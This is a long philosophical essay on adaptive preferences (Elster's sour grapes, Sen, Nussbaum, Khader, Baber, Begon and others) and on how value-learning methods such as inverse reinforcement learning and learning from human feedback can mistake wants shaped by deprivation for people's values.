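# Adaptive preferences and learning human values from behavior

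## What adaptive preferences are, and why they matter for machines that learn values

An adaptive preference is a want that has shifted to fit the restricted or unjust circumstances of the person who has it. Someone who has gone hungry for years may come to ask for little food, and a girl in a town where no girl finishes school may never think of finishing it herself. The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term in the early 1980s. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made adaptive preferences one of their main reasons for rejecting satisfaction as a measure of how well people live. Many writers in development ethics have since taken up the idea, but they disagree about what else, besides fitting bad circumstances, makes a want adaptive.

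Adaptive preferences also matter for value learning, which covers any method by which a machine infers what people value from data such as their choices, ratings or demonstrations of a task. A system trained on a deprived person's choices may treat wants that deprivation has reduced as what she values, and go on to serve them. How serious that problem is depends partly on what an adaptive preference is, and the main accounts differ on that.

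### The fox and the grapes

The title of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) comes from a fable, and La Fontaine's version opens the book's central chapter. A fox, nearly dead of hunger, sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this was not better than complaining.

Utilitarians hold that the right choice for a society is the one that best satisfies people's wants. Elster asks them why want satisfaction should be the test of justice if the wants come out of a process that settles the matter before anyone chooses. Suppose a planner consults the fox before deciding whether he gets any grapes. The fox thinks them sour, so by utilitarian standards he loses nothing if the planner leaves him out. But he thinks them sour only because he was already sure of being left out, so his exclusion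 produced the preference that is now used to justify it. Elster had made the same case in a 1982 essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, against every form of utilitarianism, whether it judges acts or rules and whether it counts totals or averages.

The process is unconscious. Wanting what one cannot have is painful, and the mind relieves the tension by dropping the want. The preface to the 2016 reissue of the book describes how a blind causal mechanism brings the fox's desires into line with the world "behind his back". A Buddhist who trains himself out of a craving may end up just as content, but Elster treats such deliberate character planning as a different process, which need not threaten a person's autonomy. The preface also raises two problems for utilitarians. If wants adapt without limit, any policy will end up satisfying them, so the instruction to satisfy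 wants no longer favors one policy over another. Even where it does favor one, satisfying a want that arose in this way does not seem to be enough.

Elster's account concerns only how a preference came about, not whether the thing a person wants or rejects is good for them. Ingrid Robeyns stresses this point in her survey of the debate, LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Sen and Nussbaum care a great deal about whether what a person wants or rejects is good for them.

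### Small mercies: Sen's version

Sen argues that the state of mind of people who are badly off can mislead an outsider about how they are doing, because feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". In a 1985 passage reprinted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, he observes that the beggar, the landless labourer at the edge of subsistence, the overworked domestic servant and the subjugated housewife all tend to come to terms with their lot. Someone who is ill-fed, unsheltered and sick can still score high on happiness if she has learned to take pleasure in small mercies.

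Adaptation covers more than the fox talking himself out of a desire. Many of the poor people Sen describes never formed the desire at all. Adaptation can also affect what people report about themselves. People who are very sick may say, and believe, that their health is fine. A system that learns from ratings would therefore encounter adaptation in people's reports, while one that learns from choices would encounter it in their behavior.

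Sen concluded that utility, whether understood as pleasure or as the fulfilment of desire, is the wrong measure, and proposed looking at functionings and capabilities instead. A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. In his stock example, most people can use a bicycle for transport, but a person without legs cannot, even if she finds it delightful. Her delight is also no evidence that she would turn down transport she could use. Opportunity matters as well as outcome because a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the one who fasts could eat.

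### Vasanti, Jayamma and Nussbaum's list

*Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) illustrates the problem with two women in India. Vasanti, from Gujarat, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and she did not see it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left and came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln in Kerala, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and with no prospect of promotion. She did not protest. Nussbaum compares her to Elster's fox, because she knew how things were and spent no energy being upset about what would not change.

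Both women lacked things on Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, the opportunities she thinks every government owes its citizens. For her, someone has an adaptive preference, roughly, when they do not want something on that list and injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed that preference. She acknowledges that her list goes against the preferences of powerful men about women and also, "or so it seems", against many preferences that women have about themselves, and she holds that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She tries to limit the paternalism (overriding what people want, for their own good) by making capability the goal, so that a woman may have an opportunity and not use it.

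### Khader's three conditions

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes on development, finds both earlier accounts inadequate. She doubts Elster's claim that the process must be unconscious and irrational, and she objects to portraying poor women as dupes of their own cultures. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she sets three conditions for an adaptive preference. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it arose in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing, and we do not think the person would have formed it in conditions that do.

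The book contains two versions of the third condition. The one just given, which Robeyns quotes, concerns what the person would have wanted had she grown up differently. The other, quoted in the review of the book by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that we believe people might be persuaded to change the preference once they examine it and experience better conditions. A preference that meets one version usually meets the other, but a conviction instilled in early childhood might never have formed in a better place and still be impossible to change now. The second version is more useful for checking whether a preference is adaptive, because one can improve people's conditions and see whether the preference changes, but cannot observe what they would have wanted after a different childhood.

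Khader also does not claim that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she wants to leave room for women who reasoned their way to it. This makes her view almost the opposite of Elster's, as two invented cases show. In the first, a boy too poor for piano lessons unconsciously comes to find pianos dull, as the fox did with the grapes, and takes up singing instead. His preference is adaptive for Elster but not for Khader, because singing does him no harm. In the second, a woman thinks hard about her household and consciously concludes that she ought to eat last and least. Her preference is not adaptive for Elster, because no unconscious process produced it, but it is for Khader if the woman would have concluded otherwise in better conditions.

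To apply Elster's test, a machine that learns values would need to know how a want formed. To apply Nussbaum's or Khader's, it would also need a standard of what is good for people, and that standard cannot come from the wants being tested.

### Three things that look alike from outside

Suppose three women in a village don't apply for jobs at a new factory. The first would like the wage, but her husband would beat her for earning it. Her choice is restricted, but her wants are unchanged. The second has come to feel that paid work is not for women like her, though she would have thought otherwise had she grown up among women who did it. She has an adaptive preference. The third farms with her sisters, eats well, likes the work and would turn down the factory job wherever she lived. Her way of living is different but sound, and nothing about her needs correcting. An employer who saw only the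 list of applicants could not tell the three women apart.

Much of Khader's book is about how outsiders confuse these cases. One mistake, which she calls psychologizing the structural, is to treat a person who is making the best of a bad situation as though she wanted that situation. A second is to overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced. Her example is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband and could endanger her income and physical safety. The woman is protecting one part of her welfare by putting another at risk, not acting from a taste for risk or a lack of self-respect. The third mistake is to see an unfamiliar way of life as deprivation and conclude that the person's preferences need correcting. Robeyns concludes that anyone who suspects adaptation should first look hard for other explanations, or they will find adaptation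 where there is none.

Even with these definitions, the line between adaptive preferences and ordinary choices under bad conditions is not sharp. Khader allows that some adaptive preferences are perfectly rational, and says the right response to those is to change the conditions and leave the preferences alone. Her reviewer asks why we should then call them adaptive preferences, when they look like ordinary choices under bad conditions. The question applies to Jayamma too. Nussbaum reads her silence as the fox's resignation, but Jayamma would have been just as silent if she had wanted equal pay as much as anyone and known that asking would achieve nothing. Similarly, Vasanti may have left because her wants changed, or because she had long wanted to go and finally had somewhere to go.

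Part of the difficulty is what "preference" means. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* suggests that poor women may prefer better conditions without desiring them. A desire is something a person actively feels, while a preference is a ranking, so a woman prefers the better conditions if she would rank them above her own when comparing the two. On this reading, many apparent cases of adaptive preference are cases where the desire is missing but the ranking is intact, and a theory that defines welfare as the satisfaction of preferences can already explain why these women are badly off. Whether the reading holds for most cases is an empirical question. If it does, it would help theorists of welfare more than it would help a machine, which has to infer the ranking from what people do.

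### How machines infer values from behavior

The oldest of the relevant ideas, revealed preference, comes from economics. An observer infers a person's preferences from her choices. If she takes x when she could have taken y, the observer concludes that she ranks x at least as high as y. Her choice ranks x only against the other options in her choice set, meaning those really open to her at the time. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper on what AI systems should aim at, includes among the method's advantages that its data are accessible and that welfare economists have studied it for decades. He also notes that it is hard to model what people want in situations they rarely meet. He has emergencies in mind, but the same problem arises when deprivation has kept an option away. For example, if no school ever admitted someone, her choices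 don't show how she ranks schooling.

Inverse reinforcement learning turns this into an algorithm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state of the world. The machine then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected sum of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. In the inverse problem, the machine observes behavior, assumes that it is optimal or close to it, and looks for an R that would make it so. Some proposals then have the machine help the observed person obtain more of that R.

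The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the inverse problem in 2000, noted that any observed behavior is optimal under a large set of reward functions, which they called degeneracy. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior because it makes every action equally good. Designers narrow the set by making assumptions about how rational people are and what they know, and Gabriel points out that such assumptions are controversial.

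A small calculation shows how such an assumption can go wrong for someone in Jayamma's position. Let V be the value of a promotion to a worker, c the trouble and lost goodwill that come with applying, and p the probability that an application succeeds. If she is rational, she applies only when pV is greater than c. If the kiln never promotes women, p is zero, and her not applying is compatible with any value of V. But a learner that has seen men succeed half the time and assumes p = 0.5 for her too will infer that V is at most 2c, and so that she does not much care for promotion. It would infer the same if years at the kiln really had reduced her interest in promotion, because her behavior would be the same.

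Designers do much of the refining of current language models, systems trained to predict text, with a third method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. After many such comparisons, a designer fits a reward model, which gives each response a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), known as the Bradley-Terry formula. Equal scores predict an even split, and if raters choose A about 73 per cent of the time, the fitted gap is 1. Training then pushes the language model towards responses that score well. A newer variant, direct preference optimization, trains on the same sort of comparisons without a separate reward model.

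The fitted score does not record why raters preferred a reply. Suppose raters compare two replies to a poor student and tend to mark the one with the modest plan as more sensible. The score for modest plans rises whether the raters were thinking of the student's interests, their own early disappointments, or what people like her usually get. It also matters whose preferences the system learns. If it learns from the student herself, her wants may have adapted to her circumstances. Hired raters may expect too little for her even if her own wants have not adapted. Sen's argument applies directly to the first case, but the second needs a related argument about who the raters are.

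### What 94 alignment papers do with values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how carefully researchers treat these issues. Smart and colleagues started with four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which value alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human values) was a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

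They judged that 79 per cent of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and that 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9 per cent start from principles. Ninety per cent treat values as measurable, and 87 per cent build on utility maximization. About 91 per cent do not say which group the values belong to. That omission matters most here, because nobody can ask whether wants formed under deprivation without knowing whose they are. Among the papers that used human raters, 77 per cent did not report how many there were. Ouyang and colleagues, whose 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions is one of the four seeds, were more explicit than most, writing that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

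In the audit, annotators classed 53 per cent of papers as treating values as static, an approach that would record a want shaped by hunger as a settled fact about the person. This figure bears directly on adaptation, but it is also the least reliable. The annotators agreed on this question only 51 per cent of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.13, which is close to guessing. They agreed much more often on whether a paper works with preferences or principles (85.5 per cent, with a kappa of 0.47). The sample is also skewed, because all four seed papers belong to the tradition of learning from human feedback, and papers that cite them were always likely to discuss preferences. Smart and colleagues note that utility maximization is built into that method. The 82 per cent figure is good evidence about that tradition, which is also the one behind widely used language models,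 but weaker evidence about alignment research in general.

### The argument in premises

Gabriel was early in applying the idea of adaptive preferences to AI alignment. He compares several things an AI system might align with, including instructions, intentions, revealed preferences and interests, and gives three reasons not to settle for revealed preferences: people want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and their preferences adapt. On the last point he quotes Sen, and adds that people may want less because they mistakenly believe that this is all they are entitled to hope for. A system that responds to preferences alone, or to preferences combined with stated intentions, could then act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination". Asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because what they say may have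 adapted along with what they do.

Spelled out, the argument needs more steps than Gabriel gives it:

1. Lasting deprivation or oppression leads many people to want less, or to want only what their circumstances allow. (Empirical.)
2. Value-learning systems take choices, ratings and requests as evidence of what people value. (Technical.)
3. Choices, ratings and requests do not by themselves show whether a want has shrunk in this way, and designers do not supply the information that would. (Technical.)
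4. So these systems record some shrunken wants as people's values and, when they act on the record, give deprived people what they have learned to ask for. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. What is good for people, or what others owe them, does not shrink along with their wants. (Moral.)
6. So a system that serves inferred wants serves deprivation: it leaves people short of what is good for them or owed to them, and scores this as success. (From 4 and 5.)

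Some critics argue for a stronger conclusion, that such systems make disadvantage last longer than it otherwise would. That requires a further empirical premise, that what the system provides affects people's options or what they later want. Gabriel does not claim this, since the entrenched discrimination he mentions is already in the data.

Sen's evidence for premise 1 included a 1944 survey of widows and widowers, but "many" could mean most deprived people or rather few, and the size of the problem varies accordingly. If the premise turns out to be weak, the argument can rest instead on the claim that deprived people's options are restricted, which hardly anyone disputes. A learner that ignores choice sets will still understate what these people want, as it did with the kiln worker. The remedy would be different, though, because better data about people's options might reveal what they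 want if only their choices are restricted, but will not recover a want that has been lost to adaptation.

Premise 3 makes two claims, one about what even unlimited data could show and one about what data designers choose to collect. The audit is evidence about the second claim, which a more careful designer could make false.

No experiment will settle premise 5. Gabriel argues more generally that studying what people do or believe can't tell us what ought to be done, since people could be mistaken, and that AI therefore can't become ethical merely by learning from existing choices. The premise has a stronger and a weaker version. Sen, Nussbaum and Khader hold, in different ways, the stronger view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Elster's argument requires only that a want which exists because of an exclusion can't justify that exclusion. Someone could accept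 this without having any view about whether the thing people are excluded from is good for them. Someone who thinks a person's good is whatever she wants will reject the stronger version but find the weaker one harder to dismiss.

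## The case for taking people's wants as they are

People who measure welfare by preferences can agree that deprivation is bad, but they object to discounting a person's wants because her circumstances shaped them. Some doubt that circumstances have shaped these wants much, while others accept that they have but deny that this is a reason to discount them.

An invented case will help compare them. A woman left school at eleven, as every girl in her village did. She is now twenty-eight, and a charity has opened a free evening class there that leads to a secondary certificate. She turns down a place and says schooling isn't for her.

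### The least-worst option

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, the philosopher H. E. Baber defends preferentism, the view that a person is better off with x than with y if she prefers x to y. For Baber, preferring x to y means being disposed to choose x over y after due deliberation with all the relevant information. People can therefore be wrong about their own preferences. Someone might choose to study Spanish only because he has never heard of Sanskrit, which he would have picked had he known about it.

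Baber rewrites Nussbaum's cases as rankings. Vasanti ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and no beatings but no home last. She believed, with good reason, that she could not have the first. When her family took her back, contrary to custom, the first became available and she chose it. This was a change in her options, not in her ranking. Jayamma, at the brick kiln, would rank a better job first, her present job without outrage second, and her present job with outrage last. Nobody was offering her a better job, so she kept her present one without outrage.

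Preferentism doesn't recommend leaving either woman where she was. A woman who prefers beatings to destitution is better off beaten and housed than destitute, but she ranks many other lives far above both, and the remedy is to make those available to her. Baber also uses rankings to explain why getting something is better than learning not to crave it. She has dieted until she no longer craves bread and cheese, but she would eat them if they didn't make her gain weight, so a treatment that fixed her metabolism would leave her better off than dieting has. If welfare were only the absence of frustrated cravings, the two outcomes would be equally good. Sen's complaint about people who take pleasure in small mercies therefore counts against theories that measure welfare by contentment, but not against one that uses preference rankings.

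On this account, the woman who turned down the class probably did so because of what came with it. Perhaps she would lose an evening's pay for sewing, her mother-in-law would make her suffer for going, and no woman in the district has ever got work with a certificate. She may still prefer schooling to no schooling, other things being equal. If Baber is right, she will come if someone removes those drawbacks.

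The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Baber criticizes Nussbaum for attributing to Jayamma a state of mind that Nussbaum never discussed with her. But Baber's own claim that Jayamma would eagerly take a better job is also a guess, since nobody offered her one. Vasanti is better evidence, because she did get another option and took it. Baber also discusses women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had put up with malnutrition and dirty water without protest. After a government consciousness-raising program, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thinks the program changed entrenched preferences, while Baber thinks it taught the women what they could get. Baber points out that the women were unlikely to have said earlier that they disliked clean water. That seems right, but their wants could still have adapted if they had stopped caring about clean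 water enough to fight for it. Their later demands fit that explanation about as well as they fit Baber's.

Baber also has to explain why some women seem to endorse their own mistreatment. In surveys she cites, a third or more of women in 19 countries agreed that a husband can be justified in beating his wife, and in Rwanda 96 per cent did. She suspects that many were reporting the local code and not their own moral views, because a question about when a husband is "justified" can be read as asking about either. She also notes that the answers changed quickly: in Nigeria the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it. This fits the idea that women were learning that other places have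 other codes, but it would also fit if schooling changed their minds or if younger women were replacing older ones in the samples. The surveys show that these attitudes can shift within a decade, but not that the women had preferred something better all along.

### When the want really has changed

Suppose Baber's prediction fails, and the woman still doesn't want to go after the charity moves the class to the afternoon, pays the women for their time and wins over the mother-in-law.

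The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended wants like hers in 2009. He starts from the idea that a preference ordinarily gives a person some reason to act on it, though other reasons may outweigh it. He then argues for a presumption that preferences which have adjusted to the available options are rational too. He separates the good ones from the bad ones by whether the person endorses them when she reflects on them. He admits that this standard needs more work, because people who reflect carelessly can endorse preferences that contradict each other, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

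Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, made the condition more explicit by requiring a person to reflect on both what she prefers and how she came to prefer it. He was answering Ben Colburn, who holds that preferences formed through influences hidden from the person are defective. Bruckner replies that Colburn hasn't shown anything to be wrong with such preferences. The cause of a preference is different from the person's reasons for it, so she can discover the cause and reasonably keep the preference.

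Under Bruckner's test, the woman in the village would have to consider both the certificate and the fact that she stopped thinking about school because nobody sent girls there. If she says that this is obviously why, and that she would still rather spend the time with her sister's children, her preference gives her a reason to stay away. If she becomes angry and begins to wonder what she missed, the test no longer supports her refusal. The weakness of the test is that a thorough upbringing can also teach people to approve of their upbringing. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that people sometimes make a related error in reasoning, by changing the meaning of the reasons behind a new preference. For example, the woman may say that school is for clever people, when "clever" has come to mean, for her, children whose parents could afford to send them. She could then sincerely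 endorse her preference without having examined the reason for it.

Dale Dorsey, another philosopher, takes no side on whether the usual examples are bad preferences, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. The daughter of a rich family might have been able to finish school but left because lessons bored her. If missing a secondary education damages a life, it damages both hers and the village woman's, and if it doesn't, the village woman's history doesn't change that. Adaptation can also be harmless. Nussbaum says it is often good when adults give up childhood dreams of being the world's best opera singer. She also discusses videos that a women's organization made to show women their options, and remarks that nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day. She cares about which preferences the women end up with, so on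 this point she is closer to Dorsey than her use of the term "adaptive preferences" suggests.

However, the origin of a preference does seem to matter for some purposes. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) compares a person who enters a religious order and wants few possessions with a woman in a patriarchal society who wants equally few. Most people would trust the first preference more, because that person had alternatives, better information and no one pressuring her. Since both want the same thing, the difference must lie in how they came to want it. Dorsey's argument is strong on whether the village woman's refusal is bad for her, but weaker on Elster's question of whether a preference can justify the exclusion that produced it.

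### Disabled people who like their lives

Many disabled people say their lives go well, so anyone who discounts the contentment people develop while lacking a capability has to decide whether to discount theirs. In 2009 the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raised this problem for Nussbaum's capability approach. She argued that the approach treats physical disability as the absence of a basic good such as bodily health, so it implies that a disabled life can't be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability. It must therefore, on her argument, dismiss disabled people's preference for their own lives as adaptive, a way of coping.

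Barnes thinks this verdict is plainly wrong. We don't dismiss a gay man's contentment with being gay, even if being gay makes his life harder. She proposes distrusting preferences that come from social wrongs, such as a kidnap victim's attachment to the kidnapper, and trusting those that come from a person's own traits. She counts disability as one of these traits, like sex and sexuality.

Evidence about how disabled people fare gives her considerable support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), research and testimony show beyond serious dispute that a great many disabled people lead rich and rewarding lives. When they don't, discrimination and poverty are often the main causes. Disabled people rate their own well-being somewhat lower than the population average, but not nearly as low as many non-disabled people assume. The entry says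 the assumption that disabled people are badly off has contributed to denying life-saving treatment to disabled infants and to counting disabled lives for less in health budgets.

Self-ratings alone can't settle the matter, because someone who suspects adaptation will doubt the ratings too. Testimony is harder to dismiss because it includes reasons. Barnes quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, describing a world built of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". But Keller could speak with more authority about the value of her life than about whether she would have been better off sighted, because that means comparing her life with one she didn't lead. Barnes also limits her claims to physical disability.

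Begon reaches a similar conclusion about most disabled people by distinguishing two senses of "adaptive". An adaptive preference may be a poor guide to the person's own interests or to what people are entitled to. The fox would be better off if he wanted the grapes and got them, but nobody owes him grapes. A malnourished widow who gives her food to her children may understand her own interests, because she cares more about her children than herself or will need them to look after her later. Her contentment is still no reason to spend less on widows' health. Begon distrusts a preference as evidence about entitlements only if the person formed it without ever having had the opportunity in question. Unlike Nussbaum, she doesn't require that the person value the opportunity. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (2020), Begon adds that all adaptive preferences lack autonomy, but only those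 that mislead people about their own interests are irrational.

Begon holds that deaf and blind people, wheelchair users and people of very short stature can have all the central capabilities if society makes decent arrangements for them. When they do, there is no reason to discount their preference for the lives they have. But if a deaf woman has never had access to meaningful work and has come to think it doesn't matter, her view shouldn't decide whether anyone is entitled to it. Chronic pain and severe paralysis, by contrast, take away a central capability however society arranges things. If someone living with constant pain said that freedom from pain was unimportant, Begon would still count it among the things others are owed. She thinks such people are rare, though she knows of no research that has looked for them.

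Begon's distinction largely supports defenders of preferences on how a person's own life should go, but supports them much less on what a government should provide. The case of the woman in the village raises both questions.

### A learner that models the options

A machine built on these ideas would still aim to satisfy people's preferences but would infer them differently. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on keeping advanced AI under human control, sets out three principles for a machine of this general kind. Its only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Russell explains a preference by asking the reader to imagine two films of possible future lives and say which she would rather live. That is close to Baber's ranking, since someone can rank a life she cannot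 get. Russell also warns against reading choices too literally. The Go champion Lee Sedol made moves that led to his loss to a computer program, but he did not want to lose. A machine could make a similar allowance for people who choose from poor options.

Russell recognizes that preferences change, which makes it harder to say which ones a machine should serve. His book's most prominent example is an algorithm that selects what people see online and can get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. His first principle makes no exception for preferences that poverty or oppression has already shaped, so a machine that followed it literally would serve those as well. The machine's uncertainty protects the person, because it gives the machine a reason to find out what she would choose if she had more options.

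Suppose, for example, that the class is worth V to the woman in the village, that the time it takes is worth 2 to her on the same scale, and that her mother-in-law would make her suffer a loss of 5 for attending. If she is rational, she will attend only if V is greater than 7. Suppose also that a learner starts by treating every value of V between 0 and 10 as equally likely. If it overlooks the mother-in-law, it infers from the woman's refusal that V is below 2 and predicts that she would also refuse a class with no penalty. If it takes the penalty into account, it infers only that V is below 7. It then gives a probability of 5/7, or about 71 per cent, to her accepting a class with no penalty, because 5/7 of the remaining range lies above 2.

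The 71 per cent comes almost entirely from the learner's starting assumption, because the woman's refusal is not evidence about whether V is 1 or 6. A learner that misunderstood her options would make a different mistake, and even one that understood them would need more evidence. It could ask her what she would do if her mother-in-law didn't mind, or the charity could offer the class on those terms and see whether she accepts.

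Baber gives three reasons why someone might choose x while preferring y. The person may believe y is unavailable, not know what y is like, or never have thought of it. To allow for all three, the learner would have to represent what the woman believes about her options as well as what they are. It should learn more from her response to a real offer than from her answer to a hypothetical question, because someone who has never seen a woman benefit from a certificate may find it hard to take the question seriously. Even the response to an offer can mislead at first, because, as Baber remarks, people for whom things have always been bad may hold back out of doubt that the scheme will work. A refusal after several neighbors have finished the class and found work would be much better evidence of what the woman wants than a refusal in the first week.

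### Refusing the better option

The hardest remaining cases are those where the learner does everything right and the answer is still no. If the woman attends for a month without losing anything by it, sees her neighbors get jobs, understands how she came to her views, and then stops going for good, V really is 1.

Baber's main reply is that people whose preferences have really changed in this way are rare. Her model of a real change is the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, in which the hostages became attached to the robbers, rejected help from officials and defended their captors after they were free. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. Nussbaum's women, by contrast, took better options once they believed those options were real. But most of what is known about these women comes from writers and programs concerned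 with women's development, who are less likely to tell the story of a woman who turned down every opportunity. Baber's theory could also be used to explain away any refusal as pessimism or missing information, and then no evidence could count against it.

Baber grants that some women, fully informed, may prefer to live by a code that subordinates them. Her theory implies that they are better off doing so, which many readers will find the hardest part of her view to accept. She says that rationality, autonomy and self-determination matter only so far as they help people satisfy their preferences, so she has no grounds for calling such a preference defective because of its origin.

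Bruckner can also ask whether the woman endorses her refusal. If she does, he will not overrule her merely because she aims low. A reviewer of his 2009 paper objected that people who aim very low to avoid frustration are wasting their lives, but he resisted this objection. Dorsey thinks critics should say what the woman loses by not having the certificate, such as independence from her husband's family, and defend its importance directly, as Nussbaum does when she defends her list. The woman's adaptation adds nothing to that argument.

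Schooling also makes the learner's question harder to answer because it changes people. The woman might be very glad if she finished the course, but content if she stayed at home. Her preferences before the course would then differ from those after it, and a learner that works from her present preferences will leave her at home.

Begon's distinction suggests a partial answer, because the woman's refusal can determine whether she attends without determining whether the class should exist. A system that allocated places by recorded demand would treat these as one question. After enough refusals it would close the class, and girls now growing up in the village would never get to choose whether to attend.

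## Correcting wants by their origin or by informed reflection

A learner could also keep people's own preferences as its standard but set aside or correct the ones that formed badly. This appeals to developers because they can test how well a preference formed without assuming that schooling, health or anything else in particular is good. A company with customers of many religions could apply the same test to a nun, a banker and the woman in the village who turned down the evening class, without judging how any of them should live.

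Some of these tests are based on how a want arose, and others on whether it would survive better information and clearer thinking. Both kinds work least well for someone who has adapted completely. Suppose this is true of the woman in the village, and she has no hidden wish to study, feels no regret, and is at ease with not wanting a certificate. If her refusal passes the test, a learner that relies on the test will treat her refusal like anyone else's.

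### Influences that work only while hidden

Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they are not autonomous. The fox, for example, never decided to think the grapes sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees, but thinks Elster doesn't adequately explain why adaptation undermines autonomy. On Colburn's account, an autonomous person has decided on her preferences for herself, and covert influence interferes with this. An influence is covert when it explains a person's preference and she is necessarily unaware of the explanation. If the fox realized that he thinks the grapes sour only because he can't reach them, he could hardly go on thinking them sour for that reason. Colburn also discusses an example from the ethics of advertising, in which an ad works through an unconscious link that the buyer would find laughable if she noticed it.

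This lets Colburn distinguish adaptation from deliberate character planning, because someone who sets out to lose his taste for cigarettes knows why he is doing it. Colburn even allows the method to be covert as long as the decision to change is not covert, so a person who fails to change himself openly might ask an expert in hidden persuasion to do it.

Bruckner replied to Colburn's article the same year in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, arguing that someone can find out what caused her preference and reasonably keep it. This point is weaker than it first seems if "covert" has Colburn's strict sense. Once she has found the cause and kept the preference, something she knows about is sustaining it, so Colburn need not object. They still disagree about people who never find out what caused their preferences.

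To apply Colburn's test, a learner would have to know why a person has a preference and whether she could keep it if she knew why. Choices don't show either of these things. Suppose the data went back to childhood and showed a girl's interest in school fading in the year after the school turned her away. The data would not show whether she had talked herself out of it without noticing, thought it over and given it up, or found something she liked better.

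In his 1982 essay, Elster offers a shortcut that would require a learner to know only a person's options and what she believes about them, not the rest of her psychology. He argues that if she wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. But wants can outlast the circumstances that formed them. The woman in the village knows she is now free to attend the class, yet she stopped thinking about school seventeen years ago, when she had no such freedom.

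A learner that can hold a conversation might instead tell the woman what it suspects and see whether she changes her mind. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent probability that a hidden influence explains her refusal. Suppose also that six in ten people whose preference came from a hidden influence would drop it on learning this, while one in ten people with other preferences would drop theirs on hearing a similar story. If she sticks to her refusal, the probability of a hidden influence falls to 0.2/0.65, or about 31 per cent. But a designer could only estimate the six-in-ten figure from people whose hidden influences had already been identified in some other way, and it is hard to see how that could be done. Telling her also influences her. If she trusts the learner, she may give up a sound preference because it offered her a plausible story about her childhood.

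A completely adapted person will often pass Colburn's test because nothing about her adaptation is hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Nussbaum and others describe adaptive preferences as ones a person has after lifelong habituation, without requiring Elster's unconscious process. Everyone in the village knows that nobody used to send girls to school, and the woman can say so herself and still not want the certificate.

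People can also resign themselves on purpose. The philosopher David Zimmerman worries that Elster cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone whose options have shrunk drastically tries to get rid of the desires that make her unhappy. A prisoner who trains himself to stop wanting visitors, for example, knows what he is doing. Colburn cites this worry and leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough to make someone independent or is only necessary. It would have to be enough before a learner could treat every preference free of covert influence as sound.

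### What she would want if she knew

In his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defends utilitarianism and argues that society should satisfy people's true preferences rather than their manifest ones. A person's manifest preferences are the ones her behavior shows, and they may rest on false beliefs or careless reasoning. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi also excludes antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice.

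In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Someone who dreads dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the dread after thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite. Brandt includes early deprivation among the sources of mistaken desires, but mainly as a cause of wanting things too much, as when a person who grew up poor can't stop caring about money.

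These tests work well where ignorance is the problem. If the woman turned down the class because she wrongly thought no employer would consider a village certificate, Harsanyi would not count her refusal as a true preference. Baber's definition of preference already contains a milder version of this test. If Baber is right that many apparent adaptations come from not knowing what one could get, an informed-desire test would correct a good share of them.

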